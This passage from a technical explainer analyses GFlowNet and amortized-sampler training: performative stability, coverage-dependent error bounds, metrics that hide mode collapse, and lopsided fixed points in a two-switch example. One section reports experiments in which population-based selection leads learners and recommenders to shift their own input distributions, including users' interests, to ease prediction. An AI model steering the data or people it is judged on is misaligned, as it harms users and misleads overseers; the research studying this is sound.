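| Model | θ | Forecast of heads | True chance of heads | Average squared error |
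|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model is less accurate but scores better, because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The forecast of a 97 per cent chance of a bank run scored best for the same reason.

Retraining converges to the stable model. Starting from θ = 0.2, which would be right if forecasts had no influence, successive rounds give 0.24, 0.248 and 0.2496, approaching 0.25. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse a version that takes one gradient step per round. Each step differentiates the loss but not the data distribution, so it omits the score term, as GFlowNet training does. This version also moves toward stable points, whereas descending the full gradient would move toward optimal ones.

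Their main theorem says when retraining converges. It makes three assumptions:

- the loss is γ-strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in θ at a rate of at least γ;
- the loss is β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes at most β times as fast as the parameters or the data;
- the data are ε-sensitive, meaning that a change in θ shifts their distribution by at most ε times as much.

Retraining then converges to a unique stable point if

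ε < γ/β

Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the coin example that distance shrinks fivefold each time.

Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any of these conditions is missing. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates forever between forecasts of 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that gradient descent can also diverge when εβ/γ exceeds 1.

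Convergence doesn't guarantee a good result. Perdomo and colleagues bound the distance between stable and optimal parameters, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives examples in which the only stable point has the highest performative risk.

Neural networks rarely satisfy the convexity assumption, so the theorem doesn't directly cover amortized samplers. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without convexity in the parameters by changing the assumption about how the data depend on the model. For GFlowNets, the condition ρ < 1 is similar to ε < γ/β, since both limit how fast the data change relative to how fast training corrects errors.

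### Why the posterior is both

In the coin example, influencing the data helps because some coins are inherently easier to predict. Even a perfect forecast has an expected squared error of 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.1875 for one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time. An amortized sampler's targets have no such randomness when R is computed exactly. The smallest possible squared error is therefore zero at both the filter and the power fault, so neither is inherently easier to predict.

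Suppose the network can represent the posterior exactly, with parameters θ*. Its loss is then zero at every point, and for any visitation distribution ν

Σ ν(x) L_θ*(x) = 0

A squared error can't be negative, so no other sampler does better on these or any other visits. The posterior is therefore both stable and optimal, however sharply the visits respond to the parameters. Whitammer and colleagues describe the visitation distribution as a set of weights on separate objectives, one per trajectory. On-policy training keeps changing the weights, but a solution that meets every objective is best under any weights. A limit on how sharply the visits respond to the parameters still matters for whether training reaches that solution.

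A sampler could gain by visiting convenient points if the loss had a minimum above zero that varied between points. In the valve example, training on simulated days used −log q as its loss. Even the exact posterior has an average loss of 0.56 on days with an alarm and 0.64 on days without one, because an alarm leaves less doubt about the valve. A procedure that could choose its own mix of days to lower the average loss would therefore simulate more alarms. Ordinary training on simulations can't do this because the simulator sets the mix.

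Zero loss uniquely identifies the posterior only when coverage is full. The sampler that lost the blocked filter and settled on Z = 4 also has zero loss on its own draws, so it is stable and optimal by the definitions above. A capacity-limited sampler can't bring every loss to zero, so it may have several stable solutions, none of which is the posterior.

### How selection restores an incentive

Without the score term, the update doesn't seek out convenient points, but the loss may still be lower there. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike test whether other parts of a training procedure can exploit this. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change in the distribution of an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. For example, a news recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning its readers'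 tastes, or by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

In the simplest experiment, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with mean zero, and is scored by squared error. Guessing zero for both is best at any single step. A guess above 0.5 for one of the numbers raises the expected loss at that step by at least 0.25, but it removes all the randomness from the other number at the next step, which makes that number easy to predict. Learners that used plain gradient descent on the current loss almost never made such guesses.

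Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts the learning rates. They ranked learners by their loss at the last step of each interval. The loss and the inner updates were unchanged, but learners in large populations often adopted the guess that raised their immediate loss. Learners that had happened to make this guess earlier faced an easier problem at selection.

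Their other small test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses a full point at the next step. An agent that learns only from its current reward should therefore defect, and agents trained without an outer loop did. When population-based training was the outer loop, with large populations and short intervals, many agents cooperated.

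They did so even when selection took place after every step and so couldn't reward longer-term investment. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection picked up a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward of each action from experience, can make the same mistake without any outer loop. When it started with a contrived, false record of a bad result from defecting, it settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. Without that record, it always learned to defect.

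The third experiment simulates a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increases their interest in its topic, and readers who like what they see come back more often. Over 20 trials, selecting among 20 recommenders for accuracy sped up learning, but it also made readers' interests change faster and more, and made the mix of users change faster. These changes were larger with selection only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Less accurate ones caused less change with selection than without it, perhaps because exploiting the effect takes some skill.

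Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This nearly eliminated the problem in the two small tests, except in some cases with ten learners and selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. It made no noticeable difference to the shift on the news site when selection was used.

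The designers kept all three environments simple and made sure that influence was possible, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. They do show that an outer loop can change what a system learns even when its loss function stays the same. Heitzig cites the work as a reason to think that a predictor could come to prefer worlds that are easier to predict.

### Choosing among trained samplers

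Developers run an outer loop when they keep the best of several saved versions of a sampler or tune its settings by comparing runs. If they score each candidate by its average loss on its own draws, the comparison includes the effect of θ on μ_θ that the stop-gradient removed from the updates.

The table compares three samplers for the two-hypothesis pump, with Z known. Lower is better for the squared errors, and higher is better for the other two scores.

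| Filter / power fault (per cent) | Squared error, own draws | Squared error, even visits | Average log R, own draws | Average log R − log q, own draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85.7 / 14.3 (posterior) | 0 | 0 | 1.54 | 1.95 |
| 94.75 / 5.25 | 0.062 | 0.51 | 1.70 | 1.90 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.024 | infinite | 1.79 | 1.79 |

The sampler that never proposes the power fault scores better than the one that proposes it too rarely when each is judged by squared error on its own draws. The posterior would still score best if it were among the candidates, but real candidates are all imperfect. Average log R is a worse criterion because it ranks the posterior last.

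The last column, average log R plus entropy, also uses only the sampler's own draws, but its ordering is correct because it falls as reverse KL rises. The problem therefore comes from combining self-chosen points with a score that ignores the direction of the error. But missing the power fault altogether lowers the average log R plus entropy by only 0.15, a difference that noise in the estimate could easily hide.

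Tuning can go wrong in the same way if a developer uses the training loss to choose how much random exploration to add. For the middle sampler, sending a fifth of the visits to evenly chosen hypotheses raises the measured loss from 0.06 to 0.15. Over a short trial, no exploration would look best, even though exploration brings the power fault into training more often.

Bengio and colleagues ban selecting predictors for their consequences, which would stop a bank's depositors from affecting the choice. The ban doesn't clearly exclude scoring a candidate by squared error on its own draws, because R comes from the fixed dataset and computing the score involves no deployment. They also require the posterior to be the unique minimizer of the training objective, and developers would need to hold the selection score to the same standard. A simple safeguard is to test every candidate on the same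 hypotheses, chosen without regard to any candidate's loss and including some that the candidates rarely propose.

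## What happens to hypotheses the sampler never proposes?

In the original pump problem, R is 6 for the blocked filter, 3 for the worn motor and 1 for the power fault, so the power fault has a posterior probability of 10 per cent. Suppose a sampler proposes the power fault once in a million draws and splits the rest 2 to 1 between the filter and the motor. If training uses trajectory balance on the sampler's own draws, the loss will be almost zero.

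### One draw in a million

The learned Z settles at about 9 instead of 10 because R/q is 9 for both the filter and the motor, which make up nearly all the draws. Multiplying each of the sampler's probabilities by 9 gives the R that the sampler implies.

| Explanation | True R | Sampler's probability | Implied R | Squared log residual | Contribution to on-policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked filter | 6 | 0.667 | 6.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
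| Worn motor | 3 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| Power fault | 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 135 | 0.000135 |

The target for the power fault was fixed and correct throughout. A program could have computed its R at any time, but with batches of 100 draws, training would do so only about once in 10,000 updates. The average update correctly raises the power fault's score, but only by 0.000023 per unit of learning rate, compared with 7.7 if training sampled the three explanations equally often.

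This sampler has a reverse KL of 0.105 and a forward KL of 1.06. The untrained sampler, which put probability 1/3 on each explanation, had 0.241 and 0.201. This sampler is therefore better by reverse KL but about five times worse by forward KL.

An object built in steps can easily have a one-in-a-million chance of being sampled, since 20 random yes-or-no choices produce any particular result about that often. In *Avoid What You Know*, Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026) show a GFlowNet that put most of its probability on one high-reward region and too little on a more distant one, even though they mixed random choices into its training draws. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) explains that this imbalance can reinforce itself because training fits the easily reached regions first, so draws concentrate there and other regions get even fewer visits.

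Raykov and Veiga contrast this with MCMC, which keeps correcting its proposals against the target. The random walk over the three explanations doesn't depend on a trained sampler for its proposals, so it would reach the power fault after about nine steps on average. But in a large space with distant peaks, a random walk could also miss some of the peaks.

### How coverage enters the error bound

A low loss would be reassuring if it guaranteed a small divergence from the posterior. In *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, Hu and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind, but it includes a factor for coverage. Let c be the total absolute difference between the sampler q and the posterior p, and let ν be that difference rescaled into a distribution:

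c = Σ |q(x) − p(x)|

ν(x) = |q(x) − p(x)| / c

The distribution ν is concentrated where the sampler and the posterior disagree. For a sampler that picks each hypothesis in one step, Theorem 3.2 is

reverse KL + forward KL ≤ c √(2L × max ν(x)/μ(x))

Here μ is the visitation distribution and L is half the average squared residual over visited points, so 2L is the total loss in the table above. The coverage ratio is the largest value of ν(x)/μ(x). It is high when training rarely visits a hypothesis that accounts for much of the disagreement.

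The proof starts from the sum of the two divergences, Σ (q − p) log(q/p). Each log ratio equals the residual at x plus log(Z/Z_θ), which is the same for every hypothesis. This constant cancels because q − p sums to zero, so the theorem doesn't require a correct estimate of Z. The remaining sum is at most c times the average absolute residual under ν. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of the average squared residual, and the coverage ratio then converts the average over ν into an average over μ. For objects built in steps, the same argument works with whole trajectories, single steps or states, depending on the loss.

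In the example, c is 0.2 and half of ν falls on the power fault, so the coverage ratio is 0.5/0.000001, or 500,000. The bound is 1.64, and the true sum of the divergences is 1.16. The next table varies the probability of the power fault, still splitting the remaining probability 2 to 1 and letting Z settle.

| Power fault's probability | On-policy loss | Coverage ratio | Bound | True sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
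| 0.01 | 0.057 | 50 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0049 | 5,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000135 | 500,000 | 1.64 | 1.16 |
| 10^−12 | 6 × 10^−10 | 5 × 10^11 | 3.60 | 2.54 |
| 0 | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |

The loss falls as the sampler gets worse. In the last row, training never includes the power fault. Hu and colleagues call the bound in such cases "valid but vacuous".

Visiting the three explanations equally often would not change the bound for a given sampler. With the third sampler and its Z frozen, the coverage ratio would drop to 1.5 and the loss would rise to 45, leaving the bound at 1.64. But the error would now appear in the loss, which can be measured and reduced during training. Computing the coverage ratio requires knowing the posterior, so developers can use the theorem to understand when a low loss is informative, but not to check whether a particular low loss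 is. Hu and colleagues also derive a convergence guarantee for samples from the theorem, which assumes that the ratio stays bounded throughout training.

### Guarantees without a coverage ratio

Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, bound the error by the worst residual instead of the average. Their measure of error is total variation distance (TV), which is half of c and never exceeds 1. If every trajectory's squared residual is at most b², then

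TV ≤ 1 − exp(−2b)

The bound is useful when b is small. If b is 0.05, TV is at most 0.095. For detailed balance, the exponent also includes the maximum number of steps, so with the same b and 20 steps the bound rises to 0.86. In the pump example, b is 11.6 and the bound is 1 to nine decimal places, which gives no information about the true TV of 0.1.

However, a large residual doesn't always mean a large error. Lei and colleagues imagine a sampler that fits a tree with many equally rewarded leaves, plus one leaf with a tiny reward ε. If that leaf's reward rises to 1, the squared residual there becomes (log ε)². With a million leaves and an ε of one in a million, the squared residual is 191, but the total variation distance is only about one in a million. The residual depends on the ratio between the true and implied rewards, while the error also depends on the missing hypothesis's share of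 the posterior.

Nobody can check every trajectory in a large space, so Lei and colleagues also offer a test based on samples. It uses m trajectories drawn from the target and n from the sampler. If none has a squared residual above b², then with confidence 1 − 2α

TV ≤ exp(2b) − 1 + log(1/α)/m + log(1/α)/n

A hundred posterior draws would include the power fault about ten times, which would show that the sampler omits it. But a developer who could draw from the posterior would have little need for the sampler. When exact draws are unavailable, the method falls back on a buffer of the highest-reward objects found so far, and the guarantee applies only to the distribution within the buffer.

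For the pump, the buffer might hold the filter and the motor, whose relative probabilities are exactly right. To extend the guarantee to the whole space, Lei and colleagues require the learned Z to match the buffer's total R, and everything outside it to have a much smaller total. The first condition holds here, since both values are 9. The engineer cannot check the second without finding the hypotheses outside the buffer.

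*Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) shows that poor coverage increases the amount of training required, because the number of samples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the largest value of p/μ over all trajectories. That value is 1.8 for the untrained pump sampler and 100,000 for the one that rarely proposes the power fault. Another theorem in the paper gives the requirement in terms of the number of states and the length of trajectories, but it assumes that training always visits every state with at least some minimum probability. Yu calls this assumption mild, but on-policy training violates it once the sampler stops proposing a hypothesis.

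Yu also uses a different loss, the squared difference between a flow ratio and 1. Under that loss, neglecting a hypothesis entirely gives an error of at most 1, so the power fault's error would be about 1 instead of 135 and even easier to overlook.

Knowing Z would help a lot. With Z fixed at 10, the filter and the motor no longer fit perfectly, because the sampler gives them the probability that belongs to the power fault. The on-policy loss rises to 0.011, about 80 times its previous value. *On Generalization for Generative Flow Networks* (Krichel, Malkin and colleagues, 2024) uses the on-policy loss to bound the average loss over draws from the target, assuming a known Z. One step of the proof shows that reverse KL is at most the square root of the on-policy loss. In the example, that bound is 0.106, just above the actual reverse KL of 0.105. With the learned Z, the square root would be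 0.012 and the inequality would fail.

### Why a sampler's own draws look healthy

Developers often judge a sampler by its importance weights, w = R/q. When the sampler is exact, every weight equals Z, which is 10 here. The sampler that rarely proposes the power fault also gives nearly every draw the same weight, 9. A common summary of the weights is the effective sample size (ESS), the squared average weight divided by the average squared weight, which equals 1 when all weights are the same.

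*Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* evaluates its samplers with 2,000 draws. In a test of that size, the power fault has a 99.8 per cent chance of never appearing, in which case the ESS is exactly 1. If the fault appears once, its weight of a million lowers the ESS to 0.0005.

Another common measure is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), the average of log w over the sampler's draws. It equals log Z minus reverse KL. *Beyond ELBOs* (Blessing, Jia and colleagues, 2024) recommends also measuring the evidence upper bound (EUBO), the same average over draws from the posterior. It equals log Z plus forward KL. The table shows all these measures for three samplers, assuming that the power fault doesn't appear among the last sampler's draws.

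| Sampler | Average weight | ESS | ELBO | EUBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 10 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| 1/3 on each explanation | 10 | 0.72 | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Power fault once in a million | 9 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.36 |

The sampler that neglects the power fault scores better than the untrained one on both the ELBO and the ESS, and worse only on the EUBO. Someone who knew that log Z was 2.30 could still take the ELBO of 2.20 as a warning.

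Xu (2026), in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*, proves that a sampler has an ESS of 1 whenever it exactly matches the target on part of the target's range and proposes nothing elsewhere. Xu built such a sampler for a mixture of eight separate peaks. It missed 87 per cent of the probability, but its ESS was about 0.99. Samplers that Xu trained by reverse KL reached only two of the eight peaks and missed 78 to 87 per cent of the probability, with an ESS between 0.91 and 0.97.

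Xu also shows that the average weight estimates Z times the share of the posterior that the sampler covers. For a sampler that never proposes the power fault, that product is 10 × 0.9, or 9. Comparing the average weight with an independent estimate of Z therefore reveals missing hypotheses, but not wrong proportions among the hypotheses the sampler reaches. For example, the untrained sampler's errors lower its ESS to 0.72 but leave its average weight at exactly 10.

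The two bounds can differ greatly in practice. *No Trick, No Treat* (2025) trained a diffusion sampler with trajectory balance, with and without a component that uses the target's gradient. Removing the component lowered the ELBO only from −1.73 to −2.62 but raised the EUBO from 1.36 to 23.00, which indicates that the sampler had lost part of the target. The paper also used the ELBO to decide when to stop some of the runs. For runs that diverged, it reports results from earlier versions chosen by ELBO, which can favour a sampler with missing peaks.

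### Where posterior draws can come from

Computing the EUBO requires draws from the distribution that the sampler is supposed to learn, which researchers get by testing on artificial targets. Of the 12 kinds of target in the benchmark by Blessing and colleagues, five come with exact samples and a known Z, and four of those also have labelled peaks. For labelled targets, Blessing and colleagues propose a score that is 0 when every draw falls in the same peak and 1 when the draws spread evenly over all peaks. The targets built from real statistical datasets, such as credit records and sonar signals, have neither samples nor labels. Good results on the artificial targets show that a method can find separate peaks, but not that a particular run on other data has done so.

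Some measures are unreliable even when computed from posterior draws. *Learning Boltzmann Generators via Constrained Mass Transport* (2025) reports ESS only from the sampler's own draws, while acknowledging that this may miss lost peaks. ESS computed from target draws had proved extremely sensitive to the cap on the largest weights. In the pump example, ESS over posterior draws falls from 0.55 with weights capped at 100 to 0.01 with a cap of 10,000 and 0.0001 with no cap. One huge weight affects the EUBO much less because the EUBO uses the logarithm of each weight.

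If a Bayesian sampler takes data as input, the engineer can test it on new simulated pairs of faults and sensor logs, because the fault in each pair is a draw from the posterior given its log. The test uses the sleep-phase loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the sampler gives to the true fault. A sampler that never proposed power faults would do very badly. A sampler that neglected them only on logs like the real one could still pass if few simulated logs were similar.

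Xu instead searches for missing peaks by starting an optimizer from many random points. The method estimates the probability around each peak from its height and curvature, then compares this with how often the sampler's draws land there. On three artificial targets, it estimated the missing probability with an average error below 0.02, using 2.7 per cent as much computation as training. It requires a smooth target with second derivatives, so it can't be applied directly to graphs or text.

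A peak can also be hard for the optimizer to find. Xu's method checks for signs of an incomplete search, and it raised no warning in 16 of 60 tests. The estimate was accurate in 15 of those 16 and wrong in one. On a cluster of 13 atoms with about 1,500 stable arrangements, 500 starts of the optimizer found arrangements that held only 3 to 4 per cent of the probability at higher temperatures. The most probable arrangements were not easy to find, contrary to Xu's expectation.

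No finite number of queries can prove that the sampler has missed nothing. Xu proves this for smooth targets by adding a narrow peak far from every point the algorithm has checked. The peak can hold nearly all the probability and change the earlier readings by no more than rounding error. In the pump example, if the engineer never computes R for the power fault, R could be 1 or 40 and every value used in training would be the same. If R were 40, the power fault would have a posterior probability of 82 per cent.

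The prior puts some limit on the power fault's posterior probability. The fault has a prior of 0.5, and the probability of a set of discrete readings can't exceed 1, so on the same scale its R is at most 50 and its posterior probability is at most 85 per cent. With a long sensor log, every likelihood is tiny, so this limit is far too loose to help.

### What a network infers about unvisited points

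Because a network uses the same parameters for many hypotheses, training it on some hypotheses changes its output for others. In a large hypothesis space, most of the sampler's behavior depends on this generalization.

Krichel and colleagues tested this on a grid with nine high-reward regions. They hid randomly chosen squares by skipping the loss for every trajectory that passed through one, then checked how well the network reconstructed the target on those squares. Detailed balance did slightly better than trajectory balance. Scattered squares are a fairly easy test, though, because a hidden square can have visited neighbours, whereas a sampler that loses a whole region has nothing nearby to generalize from.

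*Investigating Generalization Behaviours of Generative Flow Networks* (Atanackovic and Bengio, 2024) uses harder test sets. The task has 72,296 states, which are all the graphs of up to seven nodes in two colours. That is few enough to compute every flow exactly. Atanackovic and Bengio hid about 10 per cent of the states by choosing large graphs and removing each one and everything that could be built from it.

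In one experiment, Atanackovic and Bengio trained networks to copy the true flows or choice probabilities on the visible states. The samplers generalized well to the full space, sometimes matching the target better than a GFlowNet that could visit every state during training. This shows that a network can learn these functions, but ordinary training would not do as well because, as they acknowledge, the true flows through visible states already include the rewards of hidden graphs further on.

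Another experiment shuffled the rewards among the graphs, so that a graph's structure no longer predicted its reward. The correct choice probabilities were then harder for the networks to fit, though still easier than random numbers. Generalization therefore depends on regularities in R as well as in how the graphs are built. If R were high at one hypothesis for reasons its neighbours did not share, training on those neighbours would not help a network predict it.

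Even a good estimate of R doesn't ensure that the sampler proposes a hypothesis often enough. In the version of the pump problem where both parts can fail, a network might correctly estimate the flow at "both" yet seldom choose to add the second part. When Atanackovic and Bengio trained on fixed sets of graphs instead of the sampler's own draws, the sampler's distribution was sometimes badly wrong on the graph tasks, though the R that the network implied for hidden graphs was still reasonable. On the two harder graph tasks, they found a trade-off when they mixed on-policy draws with evenly spread ones. On-policy draws gave a reasonable distribution, while evenly spread draws gave the best estimates of R but a poor distribution. On simpler grid and sequence tasks, training on fixed data worked adequately for both the distribution and the estimates of R.

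Generalization can also spread a mistake. *Towards Understanding and Improving GFlowNet Training* (2023) notes that a policy that has learned to favour certain actions in one state may favour them in similar states where they are wrong. If power faults explained none of the logs used early in the pump network's training, the network may learn not to propose them for later logs, even when a power fault is the best explanation.

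## Which imperfect posterior does a limited sampler settle on?

Even if training visits every hypothesis, a capacity-limited sampler can't match all the targets. Reducing its error on one hypothesis increases its error on another, and the visitation distribution determines which errors remain. The same posterior, network and loss can therefore produce very different samplers, depending on which hypotheses training visits most and even on where it starts.

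### Two switches

Suppose the engineer wants to know whether two switches were on (1) or off (0) when the pump stopped. The readings show that the switches were almost certainly in the same position, but not which position. The posterior probability is 0.48 for each of 00 and 11, and 0.02 for each of 01 and 10. The sampler draws each switch's position independently, so it learns only the probability a that the first switch is on and the probability b that the second is on.

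Training uses trajectory balance, and we assume that the learned Z always has its best value for the current visits. We write each switch as s = +1 for on and s = −1 for off. The log posterior is then a constant plus 1.589 s₁s₂, where 1.589 is half of log(0.48/0.02). The sampler's log probability is a constant plus r₁s₁ + r₂s₂, where each r is half the log odds that its switch is on.

If training visits the four combinations equally often, s₁, s₂ and s₁s₂ are uncorrelated, and the average squared residual is

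r₁² + r₂² + 1.589²

This is smallest when r₁ and r₂ are zero, so a and b are both 0.5. The last term, 2.53, does not depend on the sampler.

On-policy training gives different answers. Its average update follows the reverse-KL gradient, which is zero when

log [a/(1 − a)] = (2b − 1) log 24

log [b/(1 − b)] = (2a − 1) log 24

The right-hand side of the first equation averages the log odds of the first switch over the sampler's own draws of the second. These equations have three solutions, in all of which a equals b: 0.5, 0.056 and 0.944. The table compares two of them with the posterior. (The solution at 0.056 is the mirror image of the one at 0.944.)

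| | Posterior | Sampler at 0.5 | Sampler at 0.944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 00 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.003 |
| Probability of 11 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.891 |
| Probability of 01, and of 10 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.053 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.53 | 2.08 |
| Average squared residual, own draws | 0 | 2.53 | 0.11 |
| Average squared residual, uniform visits | 0 | 2.53 | 6.50 |

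For example, the reverse KL at 0.5 is ½ log(0.25/0.48) + ½ log(0.25/0.02), which is −0.33 + 1.26, or about 0.94.

Neither sampler is better for every purpose. The posterior probability that the switches were in the same position is 96 per cent, and the lopsided sampler gives 89 per cent while the even one gives 50. But the posterior probability that the first switch was on is 50 per cent, which the even sampler matches, while the lopsided one gives 94.

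### Why the lopsided answer lasts

The sampler at 0.944 proposes 00 about 150 times too rarely, yet its average update is zero. Each draw of 00 pushes the first switch towards "off" because the sampler gives 00 too little probability, while each draw of 01 pushes it towards "on" because the sampler gives 01 too much. The residual at 00 (−5.66) is about 17 times larger in magnitude than the residual at 01 (0.34), but the sampler draws 01 about 17 times as often, so the two pushes cancel. The pushes from 11 and 10 cancel in the same way.

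The even solution is also a resting point, but an unstable one. If b rises to 0.51, the first equation gives an a of about 0.516, which in turn pushes b higher still. With small updates, the average on-policy path leads to 0.944 if a + b starts above 1, and to 0.056 if it starts below 1. An untrained network often starts close to even probabilities, so chance differences among its first few draws could decide which half of the posterior it ends up rarely sampling.

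Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Dynamics of Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference*, prove this pattern for the Ising model of magnets. With two variables and no external field, the model has the same equations as the switches, and β sets how strongly the variables are linked. When β is between −1 and 1, 0.5 is the only solution. Above 1, the algorithm moves away from 0.5 towards one of two lopsided solutions, depending on the starting point. At β = 1.2 these are 0.171 and 0.829. The switches have β = 1.589, which is why their solutions are more extreme.

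The lopsidedness comes from fitting an independent sampler by reverse KL. Noisy training doesn't cause it, because Plummer and colleagues' algorithm calculates each average exactly instead of estimating it from draws. They also find numerically that adding auxiliary variables to the model widens the range of β over which the algorithm reaches the best solution.

### Adding uniform visits

Now suppose that a fraction w of the visits comes from the sampler and the rest are drawn uniformly. The update still treats the visits as constant. Every solution still has a = b, so let m = 2a − 1 and let r be half the log odds of a. Over the mixed visits, each s averages wm and s₁s₂ averages wm².

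The average update is zero when the residual is uncorrelated with each switch over the visited points. Working out those correlations gives

r (1 + wm² − 2w²m²) = 1.589 wm (1 − wm²)

The even answer, m = 0, always satisfies this equation. For a lopsided answer, r/m is greater than 1, and the bracket on the right is never larger than the one on the left. The equation can therefore hold only if 1.589w is greater than 1, which means w must be above 0.629. The lopsided answers therefore disappear once 37.1 per cent of visits are uniform.

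| Uniform share of visits | Stable values of a and b | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.056 or 0.944 | 0.64 | 2.08 |
| 10% | 0.151 or 0.849 | 0.70 | 1.19 |
| 20% | 0.224 or 0.776 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.318 or 0.682 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 35% | 0.400 or 0.600 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| 37.1% or more | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.53 |

Uniform visits work because they stop the opposing pushes from cancelling, making the push towards "off" stronger. At the sampler's original answer of 0.944, making 10 per cent of visits uniform raises the share going to 00 from 0.3 to 2.8 per cent, but raises the share going to 01 only from 5.3 to 7.3 per cent.

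Forward KL improves but reverse KL worsens, because the sampler proposes more mismatched switches. An independent sampler cannot represent the link between the switches, whatever the mixture.

The 37 per cent threshold also depends on the posterior. The required uniform share is 1 − 2/log k, where k is the posterior ratio between a matching and a mismatched combination. If k is below about 7.4, on-policy training already has only the even answer. If the posterior were 0.499 for each matching pair and 0.001 for each mismatched one, the threshold would be 68 per cent.

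### The error that the gradient cannot see

Hu and colleagues give a general account of this kind of error in their convergence theory for GFlowNets. Let h be the residual at each visited point and ψ its gradient with respect to the network's parameters. A small change u in the parameters changes h by roughly u · ψ. To a first approximation, such changes can correct only some patterns of error.

Hu and colleagues split h into the closest pattern that such changes can produce and a remainder, the tangent residual. They measure closeness by the average squared difference over the visited points. The two parts are uncorrelated with each other, so

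average of h² = average of (correctable part)² + average of (tangent residual)²

If the loss is half the average of h², its gradient is the average of hψ. The tangent residual is uncorrelated with every component of ψ, so it contributes nothing to this gradient. Hu and colleagues define the parameterization incompleteness as the largest size the tangent residual can have over all settings of the network.

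For the switches, changing log Z, a and b can correct any error that is a constant plus multiples of s₁ and s₂. The tangent residual is what remains of 1.589 s₁s₂ after this correction, and its size depends on how often the sampler visits each state.

| Sampler | Visits | Correctable part, squared | Tangent residual, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Own draws, which are uniform | 0 | 2.53 |
| 0.944 | Own draws | 0 | 0.11 |
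| 0.944 | Uniform | 3.98 | 2.53 |

The lopsided sampler shows a large correctable error when all four combinations are visited equally often. On its own draws, both switches are nearly always on, so the product s₁s₂ hardly varies and an independent sampler can fit it well. The tangent residual is small because these draws vary so little.

Hu and colleagues then bound the error in the samples:

reverse KL + forward KL ≤ c (ε √coverage + (M/λ) × size of the gradient)

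The constant c and the coverage ratio are defined as in the earlier theorem, and ε is the parameterization incompleteness. M is an upper bound on the average size of ψ where the sampler and posterior disagree, and λ measures how clearly a correctable error shows up in the gradient. When training stops making progress, the gradient is zero, so only the ε term remains.

The proof also works with the tangent residual at the current parameters in place of ε. For the even sampler, the resulting bound is 1.46, exactly the sum of its two divergences. For the lopsided sampler, the bound is about 4.0, while the true sum is 2.71. The tangent residual is smaller for the lopsided sampler than for the even one (0.34 versus 1.59), but the coverage ratio is much larger (158 versus 1).

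A tabular model, which stores a separate number for each choice at each state, has no tangent residual. Hu and colleagues prove this for all three standard GFlowNet losses, no matter how often training visits each state. In the switch example, the sampler could choose the first switch with probability 0.5 and then set the second to match it with probability 0.96. This adds only one free number and reproduces the posterior exactly. With enough coverage, on-policy training would then have no lopsided resting point.

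This result doesn't cover networks that share parameters between choices, which, as Raykov and Veiga explain, couples decisions at different states and different steps.

### When the visits keep changing

For fixed visits, Hu and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent approaches a floor set by the tangent residual. Let L be half the average squared residual and ε̄ the largest tangent residual met during training. The main step of the proof is

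2L ≤ ε̄² + (size of the gradient)²/λ

If the loss is well above the floor, the gradient can't be close to zero, so a suitable update reduces the loss. With step sizes proportional to 1/t at step t, this yields the 1/T bound on the loss described earlier, with a floor proportional to ε̄². If coverage stays good, the expected sum of the two divergences is at most a constant times ε̄ plus a constant divided by √T.

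The same rates hold for moving visits if the movement undoes only part of each step's progress, which is the condition ρ < 1. The floor doesn't determine which answer training reaches, though. In the switch example, a run that starts near 0.5 has an ε̄ of about 1.59, so both the even and the lopsided samplers can satisfy the guarantee's bound on the loss. The guarantee also becomes weaker as the sampler becomes lopsided. λ falls from 0.25 at 0.5 to 0.053 at 0.944, because the switches vary less in the sampler's draws.

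A separate copy of the sampler can slow the visits down if it proposes the training points and receives only a tenth of each parameter update. Hu and colleagues show that this divides the movement constant K by ten. Refreshing a frozen copy every hundred steps doesn't necessarily divide K by a hundred, because the copy may change a lot at each refresh.

The switches show how this can go wrong. Suppose that training freezes the visits, fits a and b fully, and only then draws new visits from the fitted sampler. Fitting on frozen draws gives

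new a: log odds = (2b − 1) log 24

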